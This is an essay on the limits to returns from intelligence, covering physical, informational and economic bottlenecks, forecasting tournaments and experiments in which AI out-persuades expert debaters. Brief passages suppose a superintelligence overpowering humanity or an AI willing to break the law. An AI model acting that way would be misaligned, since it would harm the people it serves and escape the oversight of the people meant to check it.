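The fission rocket for the fastest probe would weigh more than Jupiter. A better rocket design therefore helps far more than extra fuel, and moving from fission to antimatter would put about 36 times as many galaxies within reach. After that, only the last 1% of light speed is left to gain. These figures depend on rockets working almost as well as theory allows and on very little dust between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to travel beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours.

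The accelerating expansion of space sets the outer limit, because even light sent today will never reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light sent today can reach the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are lower partly because they count only bright galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from the Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. These limits assume that the expansion will keep accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model.

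Setting out for other galaxies sooner gains a civilisation very little. Ord finds that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so leaving a thousand years late loses about 0.00002% of it. Speed matters much more, because the reachable volume grows as the cube of the speed. Probes that maintain 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. But a civilisation that leaves a thousand years late could lose almost everything if a rival leaves first.

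### Why growth in space is at most cubic

An agent can only use matter it has reached. If it spreads in every direction at light speed c for a time t, everything it holds lies within a sphere of radius ct and volume (4/3)π(ct)³. The amount of matter in the sphere is on average proportional to its volume, so the agent's holdings grow at most roughly as the cube of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes a limit on a quantity from a limit on how fast the quantity can increase. A limit of the second kind makes growth closer to linear, and light speed limits the sphere's radius in this way.

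Cubic growth eventually falls behind any exponential growth. A sphere doubles in volume when its radius increases by 26%, so after a hundred years of expansion at light speed, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith use the same geometry to find when steady exponential growth has to stop. For the volume to grow at a rate r, its radius X has to grow at r/3, so the edge moves outward at rX/3. This speed reaches c when X = 3c/r, which is 20 light years at 15% annual growth. They calculate that energy use growing at that rate from today's level would reach this limit in about 237 years, when it would equal the output of about 140 Suns.

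Greater intelligence could help an agent travel closer to light speed or get more energy from each star. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. An agent that learned to exploit this could multiply its energy supply more than fifty times, but it could do so only once, and the supply would still grow no faster than the cube of time afterwards. Growth would be closer to the square of time while the agent spread through the Milky Way, which is a flat disc, and over many billions of years the expansion of space would stop growth altogether.

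### Could a superintelligence use any available free energy?

A store of energy is only worth exploiting if it yields more energy than the agent uses to find, concentrate and convert it. This limits the claim, sometimes made by people who expect large returns to intelligence, that a superintelligence could exploit any free energy within reach. A tonne of seawater contains about 3 milligrams of uranium. An ordinary reactor, which mostly burns the rare uranium-235, could get about two megajoules of heat from this, roughly the energy needed to lift the tonne of water 200 metres. Some of that heat would be lost in generating electricity, and pumping and filtering the water could use much of what remained. A breeder reactor, which turns the rest of the uranium into fuel, could get about a hundred times as much heat. Better engineering can therefore make a doubtful store well worth exploiting without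 adding to the energy it contains.

Other stores of energy remain poor whatever the technology. The oceans hold a vast amount of heat, but little of it is free energy. With surface water at 25°C and deep water at 5°C, even an ideal engine converts less than 7% of the heat it absorbs into work. Most matter on the Earth's surface is also useless as chemical fuel because it has already reacted with oxygen, as the hydrogen in water and the silicon in sand have.

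Fusion is an intermediate case, because deuterium is available but nobody has yet built a power station that runs on it. In 2022, a US laboratory ran the first experiment in which fusion released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but the equipment drew about a hundred times as much electricity as the fusion released. The obstacle is engineering, and greater intelligence could plausibly overcome it.

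The largest stores of matter in deep space are the hardest to use. Ord points out that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or thin gas between the galaxies. Moving distant matter also takes a lot of resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers a scheme for gathering it in one place, in which only 35% of the mass within reach arrives and the process uses up the rest.

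The claim is therefore too strong if it covers every store of energy or matter, but the exceptions matter little at first. Sunlight and deuterium alone contain far more energy than people use, and both should yield a large net gain to anyone who can build the equipment.

### Is biology already near the limits?

One contributor to an AI forum, who expects machines to surpass people, argues that a superintelligence would have less room for improvement than many suppose. The contributor believes natural selection has already made cells and brains about as efficient as physics allows for their size and temperature, so machines that build with individual atoms would have no basic thermodynamic advantage over living things. The contributor also argues that overpowering humanity would take more computing than all human brains perform together, and thinks the world's present power supply could not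 support much more than that.

This is plausible for today's power grid. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use only 0.16 terawatts, but computer chips are much less efficient. Zhu and Zhu note that a single graphics processor can draw over 1,000 watts and still fall short of human reasoning. At 1,000 watts per brain, matching all of humanity would take 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity output. However, solar panels on all land could deliver about a thousand times that much. Hardware as efficient as the brain would need less than 5% of the electricity the world generates now.

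Critics replied that an AI can make up for inefficiency by using more energy and matter. Unlike a brain, an artificial mind doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food, so it could fill a factory. A jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it carries hundreds of people and flies several times as fast. The contributor agreed that energy would not seriously constrain early AI at about the human level, but maintained that it would constrain a superintelligence, because more spending cannot overcome every limit. The argument therefore depends more on how fast power stations and chip factories can be built than on how efficient cells are.

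The premise about biology is also only partly true. The enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, wastes very little energy. But crops typically store only about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, far less than a solar panel converts. By Lawrence's figures, the brain uses at least thousands of times the theoretical minimum energy for its computing. The world's plants and algae store energy at a rate of roughly 100 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if every cell were perfectly efficient, living things would leave almost all of that sunlight unused.

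## Which problems stay hard for any intelligence?

Some problems barely get easier with more thinking, however much energy is available. Errors in the data may grow too fast, the data may not contain the answer, or the calculation may take longer than anyone can wait. These limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. How much they matter depends on how close people already are to them, and on whether an agent can get what it wants without solving the problem.

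### Chaos

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. If the first measurements contain an error e, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, then the forecast lasts for

t = 2·log₂(E/e) days.

Halving the measurement error e adds two days to the forecast. Making measurements a thousand times better adds only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings, and adding another 20 days requires a further thousandfold improvement. According to an analysis on an online forum arguing that even a superintelligence would be far from omniscient, real simulations of the atmosphere stop being useful after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place predict the weather better.

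Better instruments can extend predictions only up to a limit. When a pinball hits a round bumper, an error in its estimated position might grow fivefold. At that rate, an error the width of an atom would reach a centimetre after about 12 bounces. Quantum uncertainty in the position of a steel ball is far smaller than an atom, but starting with an error that small would add only about ten more bounces, after which no intelligence could predict where the ball will go.

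According to the forum analysis, chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence because planning relies on prediction. The statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable, according to the same analysis. For example, anyone can look up how often it rains in Paris in spring, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next spring. In some systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably.

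Commenters replied that people usually deal with chaos by controlling it. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims again before errors build up, which removes the need to predict the whole game. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Chaos even helps a controller, because the effect of a small push grows as fast as a small error does.

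The controller has to keep observing the system, though. If uncertainty about the system doubles every two days and acting without observing it can't reduce that uncertainty, Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control implies that the controller needs at least one new bit of information every two days for each direction in which errors grow, which is a tiny amount of data. A rival that reacts faster can still cancel the controller's pushes, and one commenter pointed out that an agent soon loses its influence over a chaotic system if it loses contact with it.

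Chaos mostly harms plans that depend on a long-range forecast. The manager of a wind farm can't know how hard the wind will blow in six weeks, however clever she is, but she can buy batteries to cover calm periods. Engineers also design smelters and power stations to behave predictably, so chaos affects the energy supply less than it affects the weather.

### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that remains after a forecaster has made perfect use of the available information. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best forecast is 60%, and a person who always bets on heads still loses four times in ten.

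Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Choosing a better probability can't reduce the second term, which is 0.24 for the bent coin. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 on average, someone who says 55% scores 0.2425, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.24. Moving from 50% to 55% halves the error in the stated probability and captures three quarters of the possible improvement. However, p depends on what the forecaster can observe. A high-speed camera that films the coin in the air might reveal the result before it lands, so an agent that thinks of installing one can reduce the second term too.

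The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people are already close to this limit in many areas. They consider chess an exception because human limitations such as slowness matter so much in it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

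A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves gives some support to the idea that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. In the study, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 blog post, replies that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. A fifty-fifty guess always gets a Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of 0.25. The markets in the study improved on that by about 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most questions concern geopolitics, improve on it by 0.13. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of it is irreducible.

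The blog's author tried to estimate how much forecasting can still improve, using three analogies. In one, AI surpasses the best human forecasters by as much as chess programs surpass grandmasters. The analogies imply that if a market gives an event a 50% chance and it does happen, the best possible AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. The author calls much of this napkin mathematics, and the estimates are only as good as the analogies. But if the figures are roughly right, the ceiling on forecasting skill is above human level, but not very far above it.

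### Computational complexity

Some problems have an answer in the data, but finding it takes too much computing. A van that visits ten towns in a loop can take 181,440 different routes, and with 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Computer scientists know better methods than trying every route, but none that always avoids exponential growth. If each extra town doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Likewise, a thermometer a thousand times more precise adds only 20 days to a forecast.

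Some writers argue that AI can never be very powerful. Gwern Branwen lays out their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and disputes every step. The argument is that most problems that matter become explosively harder as they grow, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals, earns slightly more, and changes the world only slightly.

Few people need the perfect answer. By 2007, researchers had found a loop through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. This shows that complexity is a weak barrier to planning routes, but it also leaves very little for a superintelligence to gain.

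Approximations sometimes leave more room for improvement. The technologist Ramez Naam, whose argument Branwen was answering, used protein folding as an example of a problem whose difficulty grows too fast for computers. Exact simulation remains impractical. But according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay arguing against Narayanan and Kapoor, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90% accuracy by learning from the known shapes of other proteins, after earlier methods had levelled off at about 40%. People had been far from the limit on this problem, even though it looked as hard as any other.

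An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second could need ten trillion years, but a spy can steal the key instead. Branwen points to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how America's National Security Agency avoided the mathematics entirely by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and planting flaws in software. Similarly, warehouse owners stick barcodes on the floor so that their robots never have to recognise a room.

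Finally, Branwen argues that a slight edge can decide a contest. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating implied that it would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and therefore about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company with a 2% profit margin could double its profit by cutting its costs by 2%, and might drive its rivals out of business, but it would still save only about 2% of its fuel. Small advantages can therefore decide who owns existing resources without adding much to the total, and the complexity argument is more convincing about the total than about who owns it.

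### Chollet's ball

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, argued more generally for a ceiling, writing on social media that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and more polishing hardly changes a ball that is already nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet accepted that clever individuals aren't quite at the bound, and that machines will have faster processing and perfect memory. But he thought that people could get most of those benefits from external tools.

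A conversion ratio can be far below its upper bound, as the efficiency of Newcomen's steam engine was. Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball doesn't establish how close intelligence is to its bound now. Even a perfect ratio would not cap the output, since an agent that learns as much as possible from each observation can learn more by making more observations.

The economist Noah Smith suggested a similar ceiling a year before Chollet. He noticed that Terence Tao, perhaps the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but sounds like any other clever person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith thought people might already be near the maximum at drawing judgements from a few scattered facts. He still thought this possible when he returned to the question on his blog Noahpinion later in 2026, but argued that machines could raise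 productivity hugely even so.

A society can reinvest part of what it produces in more chips and robots and run more copies of an AI on them, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. But the added AIs and robots would still have to share limited land, energy and equipment.

Smith also expects AI to learn the know-how that firms can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. These mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no one at Zeiss fully knows how the company does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its workers. He suggests that a firm could record its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and let an AI propose improvements. Rare-earth refiners outside China might then catch up with Chinese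 refiners, who have spent four decades perfecting their methods. AI could thus directly increase the supply of physical resources, although each change it proposes would still need a trial in a real plant.

Smith's most speculative suggestion is that nature contains "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for anyone to understand or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for the rules behind ordinary conversation and made little progress, but language models learned to converse without anyone finding those rules. Smith wonders whether plasma and turbulent air are similar. If so, Chollet is wrong that people with good tools can keep up, because people who work together have to explain their ideas to each other. AlphaFold's success fits this idea, but nobody knows how many cloud laws there are to find. Because turbulence is chaotic, a cloud law for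 it could improve control and short-range forecasts but not make long-range ones possible.

### When one more nine is worth a fortune

The same gain in accuracy can bring diminishing returns in one task and increasing returns in another. Consider a gambler who predicts the outcome of a series of even-odds bets. If she is right with probability p and stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest, which is 2p − 1, her money grows on average by

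1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits per bet, where one bit means that it doubles. On a task in which every step must go right, someone with the same accuracy succeeds with probability p raised to the number of steps, if mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy | Gambler's growth (bits per bet) | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.003% | almost 0 |
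| 99% | 0.92 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

For the gambler, improving from 90% to 99% is worth more than all later improvements combined, because even perfect foresight can only double her money on each bet. On the 100-step task, the same improvement raises the chance of success from almost none to a reasonable one, and the next improvement adds even more. Returns diminish only after that. On the 1,000-step task, nearly all the benefit comes after 99%.

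A contributor to an online forum used insurance to argue that returns to better prediction diminish sharply. An insurer that pays $1 million per claim has an expected cost of $100,000 for a customer with a 10% chance of claiming, $10,000 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. Each extra nine of confidence that a customer won't claim (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%) therefore saves a tenth as much as the last. This is correct if the number of customers and the price are fixed, but the diminishing returns come from those assumptions as much as from the nature of prediction.

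Even for the gambler, a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference over many bets. After 100 bets, a gambler with 99.9% accuracy would typically have about 120 times as much money as one with 99%. Returns to accuracy also increase near pure chance, where going from 52% to 54% doubles the gambler's edge over a coin toss but roughly quadruples her growth rate. In a real market, she would eventually run out of people willing to take such bets, so her growth would stop for reasons unrelated to her skill.

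Projects that bring in physical resources often resemble the long task, since a mine or a chip factory depends on thousands of steps. But one mistake rarely ruins a factory, because engineers test parts and repair faults. A check that catches nine mistakes in ten raises accuracy from 90% to 99%. Checking has let error-prone people build very complicated things, and it reduces the advantage of a mind that makes fewer mistakes. That advantage is largest where checking is slow or impossible.

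### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments now directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes companies that guide an ordinary language model through a long research process. One such system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds in America will halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a top human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

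The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest in which people and AIs answer about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's AI had fallen to about fortieth, though another AI from the spring's top ten was again among the leaders. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking. On Metaculus's longer-running scale, the blog's author put the best AI systems at about 31 points and professional forecasters at 36, and expected the AIs to catch up in about six months. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's projection of parity by mid-2027. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans by the end of November 2026.

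These results don't refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people, especially teams of them, and the summer's leading systems had only come close to the best individuals. Even matching those individuals would be consistent with the prediction. If AI scores level off just above the best humans, irreducible error is the likely explanation, but if they keep rising, that would show people were never near the limit. The blog's author expects a clear answer within two years and thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

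Some AI developers have already made money from forecasting without superhuman accuracy. One founder told the blog's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It could search for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets a week, far more than a person could. He said he couldn't repeat that growth starting from $2 million, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. The account is his own, but it is a plausible case of returns diminishing because profitable bets run out, even though the forecaster is as good as ever.

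### Persuasion experiments

The evidence on persuasion comes from a larger, better-controlled set of experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

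The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight hours on paid research. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they achieved 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. The best persuaders Hackenburg and colleagues could find were therefore well below the limit of persuasion by text, wherever that limit is.

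The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. These results fit Smith's view better than the idea that the AI has uncanny insight into people. They also suggest diminishing returns, since three times as many claims added only about four points. However, the limit changed the AI's speed and message length together, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

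These experiments leave the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest untested, because nobody in them persuaded anyone to do something harmful to themselves. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. A further experiment did involve real money, letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person, and professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly.

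Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to the AI four and a half months earlier gave no detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus than the others.

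## What happens when thinking is cheap and physical inputs are scarce?

A good plan produces no metal or electricity until someone carries it out with machines, fuel and time. If AI makes good plans easy to produce while machines and fuel stay scarce, each further improvement in planning is likely to be worth less. The size of that drop depends on how much better thinking can replace the scarce inputs, and on whether it can make them less scarce.

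### Amodei's five limiting factors

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists discuss the marginal returns to labour or land. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring another pilot hardly helps once it has run out of planes. He then lists five factors that could limit a very intelligent AI in the same way.

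One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and chemicals react at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each depends on the last. Suppose a project needs ten experiments that take a month each, with a month of thinking before each one. Even an AI that thought instantly would only cut the project from 20 months to 10, because the experiments would take just as long.

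Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists can't distinguish between many of their theories using data from existing accelerators. Amodei isn't sure that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same data, though it could speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The weather is one, and so are three stars that orbit one another.

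Laws, habits and governments hold back some technologies that already work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight. Here he means an AI that respects human constraints. An AI willing to break the law would have more options but would still have to deal with the people who enforce it.

The last factor is physical law. For example, a chip becomes unreliable if its makers pack too many transistors into each square centimetre.

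Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He also expects AI that improves AI to matter less than many people imagine, because the other factors would still limit what the improved AI could do. His list doesn't include estimates of how strong these limits are, which matters because a limit that halves the benefit of intelligence is very different from one that removes nearly all of it.

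### A model with two inputs

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu put numbers on the idea in a working paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector, which needs bodies or machines on the spot. The outputs of the two sectors, I and P, combine to make the final output Y. With equal weights, their formula is

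Y = (½·I^ρ + ½·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution is σ. If physical inputs become 1% more expensive relative to intelligence, firms reduce the ratio of physical inputs to intelligence by about σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/I + 1/P). If I and P are both 1, output is 1. If I rises to 100 while P stays at 1, output is 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Output stays below 2 however large I becomes, because 1/P stays at 1. With σ = 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes Y = (½√I + ½√P)². Raising I to 100 while P stays at 1 now gives (5 + 0.5)², or about 30, and output keeps growing without limit as I rises.

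The table gives output for several elasticities, with P fixed at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Output at I = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

At σ = 0.5, the marginal return on intelligence falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.0002 at I = 100. Doubling P at that point nearly doubles output, to 3.92. So the model implies that a society with plenty of intelligence should spend almost everything on physical capacity.

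The ceiling on output can be high even when thinking and physical inputs are complements. In the row for σ = 0.9, output levels off only at 512 times its starting value, and ten thousand times the intelligence still leaves it far below that. Knowing that the two are complements is therefore not enough to tell whether more thinking would soon stop adding much output.

### Where the elasticity comes from

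Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 between intelligence and physical production. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they take a figure from Oberfield and Raval's research on how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. They reason that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input.

The resemblance is loose, because much of the labour in a factory is manual, and Kording and Marinescu classify manual work as physical. They also count computing hardware as part of intelligence, but data centres need copper, concrete and electricity, so intelligence couldn't grow without limit either if physical inputs stayed fixed.

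Kording and Marinescu's conclusion that returns to intelligence saturate depends almost entirely on the elasticity being below 1. They test values from 0.5 to 0.9, which all produce a ceiling, and run one simulation with 1.33, which doesn't. The height of the ceiling also depends on the weights. They give physical production a weight of 0.2, chosen to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall. Starting from I = P = 1, that weight puts the ceiling at about 11 times the original output instead of 2.8 times.

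*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for general readers, makes a good intuitive case that intelligence and physical inputs are complements. A body or machine that acts on the world has physical limits, and intelligence can only bring it closer to them. The article gives the example of a baseball player, who would still miss some balls with an infinitely clever brain because his arms reach only so far. Similarly, a smelter can't use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum, however intelligently it is run.

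The formula supports this intuition too, because an elasticity above 1 has the absurd implication that an economy could make material goods such as cars with no physical inputs. With σ = 2, for example, output is still 1 when I = 4 and P = 0. An elasticity above 1 is more plausible for services, since a video call can replace a flight, but for steel it can't hold all the way down to zero physical input.

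Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly fixed because AI grows so much faster. They cite estimates that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas US capital input grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. Treating physical inputs as nearly fixed is a reasonable approximation for a few years but a much weaker one over decades, since capital growing at 3.4% a year doubles in about 21 years.

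### Bottlenecks in research

Research is one way to overcome physical shortages, but it also needs physical inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much AI could speed up research. He treats a research project as a large set of tasks, some for machines and some for people. The tasks are complements, so the ones that go badly hold back the rest.

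Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. If a share s of the research budget goes on machines, and the laboratory spends its budget as well as it can, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

[1 − s·(1 − λ^(−½))]^(−2).

Jones takes s to be about one third, because wages make up about two thirds of research spending. Machines that are ten times as productive then speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and machines a hundred times as productive by a factor of 2.0. Even infinitely productive machines speed it up by a factor of only 2.25. They free a third of the budget for the remaining tasks, which raises the output of those tasks by half. The machine tasks also no longer limit progress, which speeds it up by another factor of 1.5.

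This probably overstates what AI can do, because laboratory machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, infinite intelligence would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

AI could do much more by taking over tasks from people. The table shows the maximum speed-up if machines were infinitely productive at every task they did, including the ones they took over.

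| Share of people's present research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI has taken over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less intelligent it needs to be. If it takes over 80% of the tasks, machines about ten times as productive are enough. Jones concludes that a large speed-up depends more on the range of tasks AI can do than on how well it does a few of them. He expects large effects in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is cognitive, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

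The evidence for an elasticity of about 0.5 is better here than in Kording and Marinescu's model, but it is still indirect. Jones and a co-author had earlier examined hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that different people's contributions were complements in every one, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the typical field. Machines might combine with people differently, though. Jones, an economist, also notes that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

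Bottlenecks can also occur within each field of research and again across the economy. If solar panels improve a hundredfold while construction barely improves, construction costs will come to make up most of the price of solar power. Jones argues that overall growth therefore depends most on the areas that improve slowly.

Even so, a small speed-up can matter a lot because growth compounds. Productivity that grows at 1.8% a year multiplies about 15 times in 150 years. Growth 1.44 times as fast, at 2.6%, multiplies it about 47 times. Jones's limits apply to the rate of progress, whereas the ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model applies to output itself. But Jones also warns that the effects of a burst of AI progress could shrink over time if new ideas become harder to find.

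### One bottleneck or many

An essay on an online forum traces many disagreements about AI to two views of economic growth. In the first, the ability of individual minds is by far the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive skills, they take over technological progress, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In the second, minds are one of many bottlenecks, along with mines, power stations, instruments and factories, so growth continues at roughly its present pace even after AI surpasses people at every cognitive task.

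The essay argues that the second picture is more plausible. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, so the main changes since then have been in tools and culture. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Many machines also have little room to improve. Electric motors and pumps already run at around 90% efficiency, so getting much more output usually means building more of them.

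The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because it is consistent with both pictures. If research tasks are complements, superhuman arithmetic should bring only modest gains while people still do most of the other tasks. In Jones's model, most of the possible speed-up comes after AI has taken over half of people's tasks, so slow growth until then is little evidence of what happens later. The author considers a version of this objection, in which growth takes off once machines master some crucial skill such as strategic planning, and replies that hardware production would still be a bottleneck. That reply is stronger than the argument from history, because even an AI that did every cognitive task perfectly would need people or machines to mine copper.

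The first picture is right, then, only if better minds can also relieve the physical bottlenecks, and do so quickly.

### Why the physical input doesn't stay fixed

The main objection to these models is that physical inputs are fixed only in the short run. A reader of Kording and Marinescu's article commented that an AI could design robots, and the processes for making them, and so gain more and more influence over the physical world. Amodei, who started the discussion of limiting factors, similarly expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them, though never around physical laws.

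In Amodei's examples, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and engineers might build the bigger accelerator that physicists need. He thinks better scientists could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took about another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei sees the delay as a sign that ideas were the scarce input. But such delays look more avoidable in hindsight than they were, and genome sequencing also became much cheaper in the meantime.

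Intelligence can get around a shortage of physical capacity by helping to build more of it, getting more out of each unit, or replacing it.

Building more capacity raises P. If I and P both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold at any value of σ, so output can grow this way without a high elasticity. When intelligence is almost unlimited and σ is 0.5, output is twice P and grows as fast as P. If P grows at 3.4% a year, output doubles in about 21 years. If AI could direct construction well enough to raise P's growth to 15% a year, output would double in five. The ceiling at 2 therefore applies only to a given stock of machines, and the long-run return to intelligence depends on how fast factories can build more factories.

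A better design gets more out of each unit of physical input, as the hypothetical plastic solar film would. A general version of Kording and Marinescu's formula includes a multiplier on P that could represent such improvements, but they fix it at 1 and list technological change in physical production as a subject for future research. Their model therefore leaves out the invention of better machines, one of the main ways intelligence has increased physical output.

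Replacing physical inputs with thought raises the elasticity. For instance, a reliable simulation can replace some of the crash tests for a new car, and a video call can replace travel to a meeting. This helps research and services more than mining, since no simulation can replace the ore in a steel beam.

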